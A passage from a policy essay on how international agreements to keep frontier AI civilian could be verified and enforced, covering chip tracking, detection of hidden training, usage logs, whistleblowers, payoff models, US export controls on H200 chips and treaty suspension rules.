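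In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, which need not stand out. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, or as they left the factory, then check that they stayed where they were supposed to be.

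Several methods of checking compliance could be in use within about a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald wrote mainly for the US agency that enforces export controls, but they expect the same methods to help with international agreements. They rate each method's likely effectiveness as low, medium or high.

Checking shipping documents rates low because people can forge them. Visiting a site and comparing serial numbers with the records rates high, but it is slow and expensive, and inspectors have to make sure the equipment is real. A 2026 indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China in a scheme that used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby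 embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had moved the chips to another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

A cheaper method, also rated high, estimates a chip's distance from the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known location sends a challenge to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide server network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version. The method works only once the chips are installed and connected, and a sophisticated owner may be able to distort the timing.

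All these methods become less useful as the number of chips falls. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He considers groups of chips that small "effectively undetectable". A single server with eight such chips can also run many published models for a small team of intelligence analysts.

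### Checking what a declared site is doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing, preferably without seeing the owner's models and data. The most direct source is the chip itself. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then issue a signed certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which result.

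Current chips are not secure enough for a state to trust a rival's certificates. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse measurements of a site's electricity use are available today. Chips that reliably count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. Ansari thinks a treaty could rely on hardware that reveals tampering but can't prevent it, much as nuclear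 inspectors rely on seals.

Random sampling can make up for some distrust of the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a guarantee processor to each AI chip, inside a protective enclosure, to record or restrict what the chip does. A state might corrupt some of these devices during manufacture, so inspectors would pick one finished device in 1,000 at random and test it thoroughly. Each corrupted device has a 0.999 chance of escaping selection. If there are 1,000 of them, the chance that all escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of selecting at least one is therefore

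1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent, and the inspectors catch the batch that often if their test recognises every corrupted device it examines. With 3,000 corrupted devices the chance rises to 95 per cent, but with 100 it is below 10 per cent. Sampling at this rate is a reasonable defence against a state that needs thousands of chips to train a large model. It is a poor one against a general staff that needs a few dozen to run a model somebody else has trained.

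Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems, because both sides can examine their designs and engineers can add the devices to existing data centres. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between servers, so a checker could see whether it matched the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a newer design that monitors only the connection between a whole group of chips and the outside world.

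A checker can use analog sensors to estimate how much work a site's chips did, then compare that total with the work the site declared. A trusted computer re-runs random pieces of the declared work to confirm that they give the stated results. For example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the sensors suggest that the chips were busy throughout, but the declared work accounts for only 6.9 million chip-hours, the gap is equivalent to more than 400 chips working all month. Hidden work might explain the gap, but so might inefficient software and imprecise meters. Baker and colleagues expect significant margins of error even when these methods are mature, and a modest military project could fit within those margins.

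Inspectors could also limit what a site can do. When many chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange corrections to its weights, which can amount to as much data as the model itself. A chatbot answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything else. The chips could still answer questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this fixed arrangement and a more flexible one, with an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect or how much data can pass between them. Scher and Thiergart believe the fixed groups would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code, though inspectors would need access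 to the site.

Limits on connections between chips would help enforce a cap on training, but they would not restrict most military use, which is inference. A group of 128 chips is also big enough for a good deal of fine-tuning.

### Detecting hidden training

Researchers have made the most measurable progress on telling whether a chip is training a model or running one. Training has a physical signature. The model first processes a piece of text, as it does when running, and the software then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much as processing it.

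Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether someone could disguise training. They recorded nine routine readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their 1,404 runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing. They used these recordings to build a classifier, a program that distinguishes training from other work. Over five rounds, they invented disguises for training and rebuilt the classifier to recognise them. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left each of 20 families of disguise out of its examples in turn and tested it on the missing family.

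The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time overall. Its accuracy on unfamiliar disguises averaged about 95 per cent, and it caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several chips at once. Performance fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version. Rahman and Tajdari compare that case to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Such theft is a plausible risk when the developer is a state with an intelligence service. All the results assume that the site's owner can't falsify the readings, so they depend on the secure hardware that Ansari considers immature.

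An inspector can use a separate sensor instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped one to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip. The monitor was trained only on reference recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by frontier standards. The method's main weakness is that if the reference recordings are corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving any false alarms that would reveal the problem.

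This is encouraging for a treaty that caps training, but it helps little in checking compliance with a peaceful-purposes clause, because the power a training run draws doesn't show whether the model will be used to read medical X-rays or military radar images.

### Why purpose is hard to see

A chip has no access to most of the facts that make a use military. It receives numbers, multiplies them and returns other numbers. Aarne and Petrie, who are optimistic about what hardware could do for international agreements, accept that "maliciousness" is not a property of the computation and more often depends on what people do with the result. They consider whether a chip could lock itself if used for a military purpose such as operating a drone, but concede that it would be hard for the chip to detect even that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

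Fujimoto and Benz explain that arms control has relied on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently against objective standards. This gives nuclear inspectors an advantage, because there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Some researchers hope to fill the gap by studying a model's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz don't think these methods yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even perfect knowledge of a model's workings would only show what it could do, without revealing how anyone was using it.

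Some military purposes leave traces in the data, such as labelled images of armoured vehicles or a request to rank artillery positions for attack. But a request to schedule forty lorries may contain no sign of its purpose, and a checker cannot tell from the data whether a war is lawful. The checker therefore needs evidence from outside the computer about who the user is and what happened to the output.

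### What customer records can show

Companies that sell AI chips or access to models know a fair amount about their customers. American exporters already check names, addresses and financial statements, and Avellar and Grunewald propose more thorough checks in high-risk cases. The seller would collect details of the customer's owners, directors and intended use, and a written assurance that the customer won't use the product for military purposes. It would then compare the names with government lists, including one of military end users. An independent auditor could confirm that the seller had carried out these checks.

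Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these identity checks as medium. They give only a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. The comparison might expose a small biology laboratory that bought an implausible amount of computing power, but a sophisticated buyer can set up a plausible business. Auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer gets a medium rating, though it doesn't show what the customer uses that power for.

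The difference between the ratings makes sense, because a customer's identity is fairly stable and leaves traces in company registers, bank accounts and contracts, while the customer's purpose can change the day after the sale. Identity checks before a sale don't provide continuing supervision. Customer records are also least informative about mixed businesses. A manufacturer of airliners and fighter jets would pass an honest identity check, but the records would not show which engineers used the model for which aircraft.

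### What usage logs can show

When a supplier runs the model on its own computers, it can keep a record of every session. These records are the most direct evidence of what people ask the model to do, but there are far too many for anyone to read, so the supplier has to use a classifier to pick out suspicious sessions.

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions, of which 1,000 are military. Suppose also that the classifier detects 95 per cent of military sessions and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others. These figures are assumptions, and generous ones for a task as vague as recognising a military purpose. The classifier would then produce:

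- 950 correct flags, which is 95 per cent of 1,000;
- 99,990 false alarms, which is 1 per cent of the other 9,999,000 sessions;
- about 101,000 flags altogether.

Only 950 of roughly 101,000 flagged sessions, or 0.9 per cent, would be military. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 8,400 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers would spend nearly all of that time reading the private sessions of people who had done nothing wrong. Because military sessions are so rare, improving detection from 95 to 100 per cent would hardly help. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would make about half of the flags correct.

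The supplier can do better by looking at accounts instead of single sessions. If all 1,000 military sessions came from one account, the classifier would flag about 950 of them. An ordinary account with 1,000 sessions would have about 10 flags on average, so the military account would be obvious. Real customers would be harder to tell apart, because a defence journalist or a maker of war games might also collect hundreds of flags, and a careful military user could spread the work across several accounts. Still, the calculation suggests that logs are more useful for finding military users than for classifying individual uses.

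Logs are also useful only if the supplier can see them. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor all inference because the checker has to know about every copy of the model. They suggest keeping the weights in a well-secured data centre and monitoring it closely. This can't work for published weights, and Anthropic's experience with Claude Gov suggests that it won't work on a classified network unless the customer agrees.

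### Reviewing records without exposing them

Governments and companies might allow a review of their logs if the reviewer learned nothing except whether they had complied. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some recent chips, could make this possible. The parties first agree on a review program and inspect its code. The company then supplies its encrypted logs, and the hardware allows only the approved program to read them. The program issues a short result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature to show that nobody altered it.

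The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. They used it to run confidential safety tests, which is easier than looking for forbidden uses because a test has a defined set of questions and answers.

Somebody still has to decide what the program should look for. Baker and colleagues discuss fixed tests, human auditors and AI auditors. A fixed test is predictable but has to anticipate every kind of violation. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but they remember it afterwards. An AI auditor can also follow up, and its operators can erase its memory when it finishes. Scher similarly proposes, for AI research, that an AI system read a company's code and report only possible violations. The inspectors would have to be sure that every review took place and that nobody had manipulated the system.

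An AI auditor could probably apply a rule against ranking targets reasonably well, because the log contains both the request and the answer. No auditor, however capable, could apply a rule against aggression from the log alone, because it doesn't contain the diplomatic and military facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. The privacy technology doesn't show whether the logs are complete. Checking that requires network taps and secure chips that engineers are still developing.

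### Asking the people involved

The people who use a model generally know what they are using it for, so they are the best source of information about that purpose. A treaty could require each party to protect staff who report violations, give them regular private contact with inspectors, and pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and Scher notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

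Inspectors could also seek information from staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI laboratory could have them too. Scher also proposed having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is taking place. He proposed these measures to enforce a ban on AI research, but most of them would also suit a promise to keep a laboratory civilian.

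A violation is harder to hide when more people are involved. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including staff at Microsoft, and 1,254 to an early version of Google's Gemini. A company could hardly turn a project that size over to military work without many of these people noticing. But the number of people needed may fall as AI systems do more of the engineering. Using a finished model takes very few people, so Baker and colleagues doubt that staff reporting would reliably reveal small deployments. A targeting cell, for example, might consist of a dozen officers, vetted for loyalty and liable to prosecution if they talk.

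An order from their leaders might change what those officers are willing to report. In 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Scher cites this as a precedent for leaders instructing their staff to take a treaty seriously. Such an order would help little if the leaders themselves had ordered the violation.

### Secrecy at military sites

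An army might refuse to let anyone read its logs, even if they showed each user's purpose perfectly. This obstacle is separate from the difficulty of recognising a purpose, since inspectors with full access to an army might still be unable to tell what a supply timetable was for.

An army that keeps to the clause still has reasons for secrecy, because a record of what its headquarters asks a model would reveal what it knows, what it doesn't know and what it is planning. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control treaties are so rare. They argued that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying, and that a state may decide the loss of security outweighs the benefit of the treaty. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that this problem depends on how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian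 uses of a technology, and on how widely both armies and civilians use it. Military and civilian uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart, and both armies and civilians use it widely. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

The Soviet Union's objections to inspections on its territory delayed arms control during the Cold War. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how the agreements of the early 1970s avoided the problem by relying on satellites, seismographs and espionage. This was possible because missile silos are visible from above. Satellite images can reveal an army's data centre but not what the AI there is used for. Companies can also resist inspections to protect trade secrets, as the American pharmaceutical industry did in the 1990s when it lobbied against adding them to the Biological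 Weapons Convention.

A treaty right to inspect may not be enough to check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the other party cannot refuse, but Scher reports that no party has ever used this power.

Aarne and Petrie hope that guarantee processors could reduce the conflict. A military data centre would have no outside connection and would release only brief, verifiable statements that it had complied with the rules. The army would have to be convinced that the devices weren't spying on it, and its rivals that the army hadn't tampered with them. Both sides could therefore examine the designs, oversee the manufacturing and take random samples apart. Nobody has yet built such a system to the standard that rival states would demand.

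Governments may agree to disclose where their chips are before they agree to disclose what the chips do. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres much less sensitive than the models and data inside them.

### Which obligations are easiest to check

Some obligations a drafter might choose are much easier to check than others. The table ranks four of them from easiest to hardest.

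| Obligation | What a checker has to establish | Best evidence now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a named facility civilian | Who works there, for whom, and what leaves the site | Resident inspectors, contracts, staff interviews | Copies and derived models after they leave |
| Don't let armed forces use the model | Who the users are and whom they work for | Customer checks, military purchasing records, staff reports | Intermediaries, and weights the army already holds |
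| Don't use a model for a named function | What people ask the model and what they do with the answer | Staff reports, examination of specialised systems, logs on hosted services | Small or ambiguous uses on closed networks |
| Don't use a model for aggression | Whether an operation is unlawful and whether the model contributed | Public evidence of the attack itself | Secret plans, disputed law and the model's part in events |

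A pledge about a facility is the easiest to check because inspectors know where to go and can stay there. They can examine contracts, get to know the staff and, since the site is supposed to be civilian, insist on access without entering a military base. However, they should be confident only about what happens at the site. If the pledge also covers copies and derived models, that part is no easier to check than a general ban on military users.

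A ban on military users is the next easiest to check because organisations leave records. Armies sign contracts, publish some of their budgets and train their staff, and the Pentagon has announced its use of commercial models. A government under a ban would stop announcing such use, but it would struggle to give a model to hundreds of thousands of people unnoticed. A few officers using published weights would be much harder to find.

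A ban on functions is usually harder to check than a ban on users because inspectors need information about both the user and the task. It may be easier to check if the function requires a specialised product, but it will be harder if any general model can perform the function. Inspectors could examine a targeting product that a contractor sells to several armies, including its training data and instruction manual, more easily than they could discover whether one officer had consulted a chatbot.

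A ban on aggression would be the hardest to check, even though an invasion is easy to detect. Inspectors would have to show that the attack was unlawful, which the attacker would deny, and that a frontier model had contributed to it, which perhaps only the attacker's records could prove. They would find almost no evidence before the attack, because planning a lawful defence can involve the same maps, timetables and software as planning an invasion.

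This ranking is a problem for the function list, because inspectors often could not tell whether a party was complying with it. One remedy would be to add a duty that is easier to check, requiring each party to declare which of its military organisations use frontier models, which suppliers they use and where the computers are. Inspectors could compare the declarations with purchasing records and chip inventories, and an undeclared military system would be a breach whatever its function. Inspectors would still have to rely mostly on staff and intelligence services to learn what the declared systems were doing.

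## Winning agreement and responding to breach

Any useful clause would require a government with a strong military AI programme to give something up, and compliance is so hard to check that the government couldn't be sure its rivals had given up as much. It might still agree in return for an equal limit on a rival, technology it lacks, or relief from a danger both sides fear.

### When restraint pays

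States seldom give up effective weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a review by the Washington think tank CNAS of past attempts to limit weapons, finds that a weapon's military value influences success more than any other factor. It also concludes that armies show restraint in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, for example, declared that the 1925 protocol against poison gas would stop binding them if another state broke it.

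That fear restrains a state only if the state expects the other side to notice a breach. The table shows this for two rivals that have promised not to use AI to rank targets. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the promise | B secretly breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A secretly breaks it | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

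Both states do better if both keep the promise than if both break it. But if neither can detect a breach, each does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other state keeps the promise, and 1 instead of 0 if the other state breaks it.

Now let *p* be the chance that the victim sees a breach in time to respond in kind, which leaves both states with 1. A state that breaks the promise while its rival keeps it can expect

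*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 = 5 − 4*p*.

Keeping the promise is worth 3, so restraint pays only if *p* is above 50 per cent.

Even then, each state has to trust the other to some extent. If a state keeps the promise while its rival breaks it, the state gets 1 if it notices the breach in time and 0 if it doesn't, which averages to *p*. It would have got 1 by breaking the promise too. If *q* is the chance that the rival will keep its promise, restraint is worth 3*q* + *p*(1 − *q*) and breach is worth *q*(5 − 4*p*) + (1 − *q*). The last column below shows the value of *q* at which the two are equal, *q* = (1 − *p*) / (3*p* − 1).

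| Chance of seeing a breach in time | Expected payoff from breaking the promise if the rival keeps it | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | Restraint never pays |
| 50% | 3.0 | 100%, and then only break-even |
| 60% | 2.6 | Above 50% |
| 75% | 2.0 | Above 20% |
| 90% | 1.4 | Above 6% |

The threshold also rises with the value of a successful secret breach, so a ban needs better inspection when armies badly want what it forbids. If such a breach were worth 9 instead of 5, the chance of detection would have to exceed 75 per cent to deter it. If it were worth 4, about 33 per cent would be enough.

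Detecting a breach in time is especially hard with AI. CNAS points out that a state could update its software after inspectors left, far more easily than it could build more missiles. If the victim learned of the breach only after losing a battle, the discovery would add little to the case for restraint. False alarms, which the example leaves out, would make restraint even less attractive, since a state might respond in kind to a breach that never happened.

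### Equal limits, supply and narrow bans

The three bargains restrict different states.

| Bargain | Whom it restricts | Who stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Equal limits on rivals | The armed forces of every party | States that don't join |
| Supply in return for civilian use | The recipient | The supplier, unless it accepts limits too |
| Narrow ban on shared dangers | Every party, for the listed functions only | Every party, for all other military uses |

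Equal limits are easiest to negotiate when few states need to take part. According to CNAS, the United States and the Soviet Union could make complicated rules work partly because only two parties had to agree and partly because the rules covered peacetime stockpiles instead of wartime use. A clause on frontier AI could also begin with two parties, the United States and China. But it would restrict what armies do in war, and other countries could keep using published models.

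An equal rule can also have unequal effects. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A ban on military use would take that lead away from the United States, while a cap on training might preserve it, so each government would probably prefer a different "equal" limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with unequal fleets by allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five given to Britain or the United States. That spared all three a costly race for a time, but Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice of withdrawal in 1934.

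Unlike equal limits, a supply bargain offers states help with peaceful uses of AI. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the nuclear and chemical inspection agencies both offer their members similar help in their own fields, which gives states a reason to join. In July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced plans for a Global Fund for AI to spread skills, data and "affordable computing power" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He did not propose a civilian-use condition, but such a fund could include one.

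Critics can fairly object that such bargains restrain only the weaker party. A country without its own frontier developers would promise that its army would not use the technology, while the supplying country's army continued to use it. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to soften a similar imbalance by committing all parties, including those with nuclear weapons, to negotiate on disarmament, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons more than fifty years later.

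A joint laboratory answers the objection better because a civilian-facility pledge would also apply to the largest contributor, though that country could keep a separate military programme at home. Strong recipients can also refuse the offer. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, notes that White House adviser David Sacks described China as "rejecting" an American chip just as Washington was making it easier to buy. Supply bargains could spread a civilian-use rule among countries that depend on foreign AI, but they probably can't restrain the countries that lead in AI.

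A narrow ban would require powerful states to give up less. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing in mid-2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He thought countries did broadly agree that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). He also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and wanted the United States and China to discuss it. The two countries' reported understanding about human involvement in military decisions is a step in the same direction.

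Nuclear command is a promising subject for a ban because neither government has an obvious interest in letting software start a nuclear war. Both would have little reason to cheat, so the ban could survive with modest inspection. For the same reason, it would change little of what armies do now. Using AI to rank targets is much harder to give up, especially if American forces did use a chatbot to find targets in Iran.

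The history of arms control suggests that even a narrow ban should be absolute. CNAS contrasts the successful ban on blinding lasers with early limits on submarines and bombing, which collapsed in wartime. The laser ban still lets armies dazzle people temporarily, but it prohibits blinding lasers outright, whereas the early limits allowed some attacks but not others. A rule against any AI system ordering a nuclear launch would resemble the laser ban, while a rule that let AI rank some kinds of target but not others would resemble the limits on bombing.

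### Military end-use conditions on exported chips

The United States already offers a version of the supply bargain to buyers in China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents there. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now considers each application individually if the exporter certifies several things. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exporter must ensure nobody will use the chips for military, intelligence or weapons-related purposes.

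The other conditions show how little of this anyone can check directly:

- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network.
- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States.

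The laboratory test is the most rigorous of these, but it only confirms how powerful the chips are. The volume cap protects American customers and limits China's total computing power, but it does not affect how Chinese buyers divide that power between civilian and military uses. BIS depends on customer screening and any intelligence it can gather to enforce the ban on military use.

The supplier also gains from the bargain. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, said that selling the H200 to China "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (BIS, 2026). That commercial interest could make the United States reluctant to cut off a buyer unless the breach was flagrant.

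Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent chips abroad that it might not have been licensed to import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion that providing cloud computing did not count as an export. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had narrowed the gap by warning that training AI models on such chips might need a licence if it could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But Wiley's earlier alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* explains that this requirement applied only when there was "knowledge" of such a use. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* suggests that the warning might make it easier for BIS to argue that a cloud company should have known about the use.

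A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 relies much less on purpose. Under its main test, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. A licence is also needed if the data centre takes on such customers after the original sale. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to obtain one.

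This test depends on where the customer's parent company is based, which an exporter can usually find in company records, rather than on what the customer intends. It treats a Chinese hospital chain and a Chinese missile designer alike. That makes sense for a government trying to limit a rival's total computing power, but it isn't a peaceful-purposes condition, because a customer can't pass the test by staying civilian.

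The new rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 H200 chips. An army would need far fewer chips to run an existing model for a small group of analysts. Below the threshold, the exporter's duties still depend largely on what it knows about the end use.

The same rule formally removed an export control on model weights. According to the National Law Review, that control had covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, but the government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control. American civilian-use conditions therefore apply mainly to chips, which, unlike weights, can't be copied.

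Enforcement has concentrated on smuggling. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a post on a data-centre company's blog, mentions enforcement over $160 million in smuggled chips around the time of the January rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were seeking records of an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia chips, amid questions about whether officials had mishandled it. Tracing where chips went doesn't establish that an army used them, and a buyer that received its chips lawfully could divert them without customs officers detecting it.

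### Civilian chips on the battlefield

In the same July speech, Guterres said that the UN's dialogue concerned civilian AI but that "the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield". He gave no examples and immediately called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* adds that Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024, though this doesn't show which chips the drones carried.

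The clearest evidence is a June 2025 report by Ukraine's military intelligence agency that it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and cameras, in the wreckage of a Russian V2U attack drone. This supports Guterres's claim about chips, but the American licensing rules cover advanced data-centre chips, and a Jetson is far too weak to count as one. Distributors sell such modules in large numbers, and American restrictions on trade with Russia evidently did not keep this one out of the drone.

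Data-centre chips are unlikely to turn up in wreckage. An H200 used to plan an attack would stay in its rack hundreds of kilometres away and look the same as one used for weather forecasting. Evidence of this kind of military use comes mostly from procurement announcements and leaks, so we can infer little about how common it is from the absence of captured hardware.

### Consultation and referral

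When one party suspects another of a breach, the mildest response is to ask for an explanation. Wasil and colleagues describe how the 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons created a joint commission in which American and Soviet (later Russian) officials settled disputes confidentially and by consensus. The commission resolved several disputes, but its successor under the New START treaty did not, because Russia had stopped attending. In January 2023 the United States reported that Russia was not complying, and the following month Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine.

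Both governments said they would keep to New START's limits on warheads anyway. But Russia had already halted inspections, and the United States later revoked Russian inspectors' visas, so each side had less evidence that the other was complying. An AI treaty could try to avoid this by requiring inspections to continue during a dispute, although nobody could force a nuclear power to admit inspectors.

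A treaty can also allow a breach to be referred to an outside body. The IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council after an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002. Sanctions followed, but Iran accepted detailed limits in return for relief only in 2015, thirteen years after the exposure. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran then gradually stopped complying. A process that slow would lag far behind AI development, and China and the United States could each veto any Council measure against themselves.

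Members of the chemical weapons treaty can impose a smaller sanction without the Security Council. They suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. A joint AI laboratory could similarly take away a member's vote and its researchers' access, which would hurt more if the laboratory's models were among the best.

### Cutting off supply

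Withholding chips or model access is the natural penalty in a supply bargain. In the payoff example, suppose each state also receives model access worth 4 until it is caught in a breach. Keeping the promise is then worth 7. Breaking it is worth 9 if nobody notices in time, but only 1 if somebody does and the supplier ends access. If *p* is the chance of detection, a state does better by keeping the promise when 9 − 8*p* is below 7. Detection therefore has to be more than 25 per cent likely, compared with 50 per cent without the model access.

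If the recipient has copied the weights, it keeps the supply's value of 4 even after the supplier cuts it off. A detected breach is then worth 5 instead of 1, and the necessary chance of detection returns to 50 per cent. The supply no longer gives the recipient any extra reason to comply.

Unlike nearly everything else a state can supply, copied model weights don't wear out or need resupply. A reactor needs fuel, and chips eventually fail or become outdated. Although India kept its Canadian reactor after the 1974 test, Canada knew where the reactor was. A supplier of weights could demand that the recipient delete them, but it couldn't confirm that no copy remained.

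The copy does lose value as newer models appear. If it were worth half as much by the time of the breach, the required chance of detection in the example would be 33 per cent. The threat of cutting off future models therefore works best while AI is improving quickly and the recipient has no other supplier. It may hardly work against an army that only wants to sort intercepted messages, since last year's model could be good enough.

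A supplier can avoid the problem by selling access over a network, but few armies would accept that for secret work. Finke also mentions, but does not assume, an arrangement in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. If the keys also controlled inference, withholding one could stop a copied model from running on the locked chips, but not on chips from outside the system.

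### Suspension under Article 60

If a treaty has no penalties of its own, the parties can use Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which allows suspension for a "material breach", such as the violation of an essential provision. An undeclared military AI system might qualify, while a late annual report probably would not. Drafters can reduce disputes over what qualifies by stating in the treaty which articles are essential.

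If one state breaches a two-party treaty, the innocent party may suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, the usual responses are a unanimous decision by the other parties or suspension by a specially affected state, but Article 60 also allows any innocent party to suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example, since one state's secret weapons can endanger all the others. Breaching a ban on AI target ranking among rival armies would probably meet this test, but breaking a promise to keep a shared laboratory civilian might not.

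The procedure is slow for a dispute about software. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. The treaty can set a shorter period.

Suspension would also suit some bargains better than others. Under equal limits, it would let the victim respond in kind, and the threat of that response gives each party its reason to comply. Under a supply bargain, the supplier would do better to stop deliveries but keep the rest of the treaty in force, so that the recipient's duties and any inspections continued. Under a ban on AI in nuclear command, responding in kind would make little sense, because a second automated launch system would increase the danger that led to the ban. The other parties would need a different response, such as public exposure or trade sanctions.

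### Designing the right to withdraw

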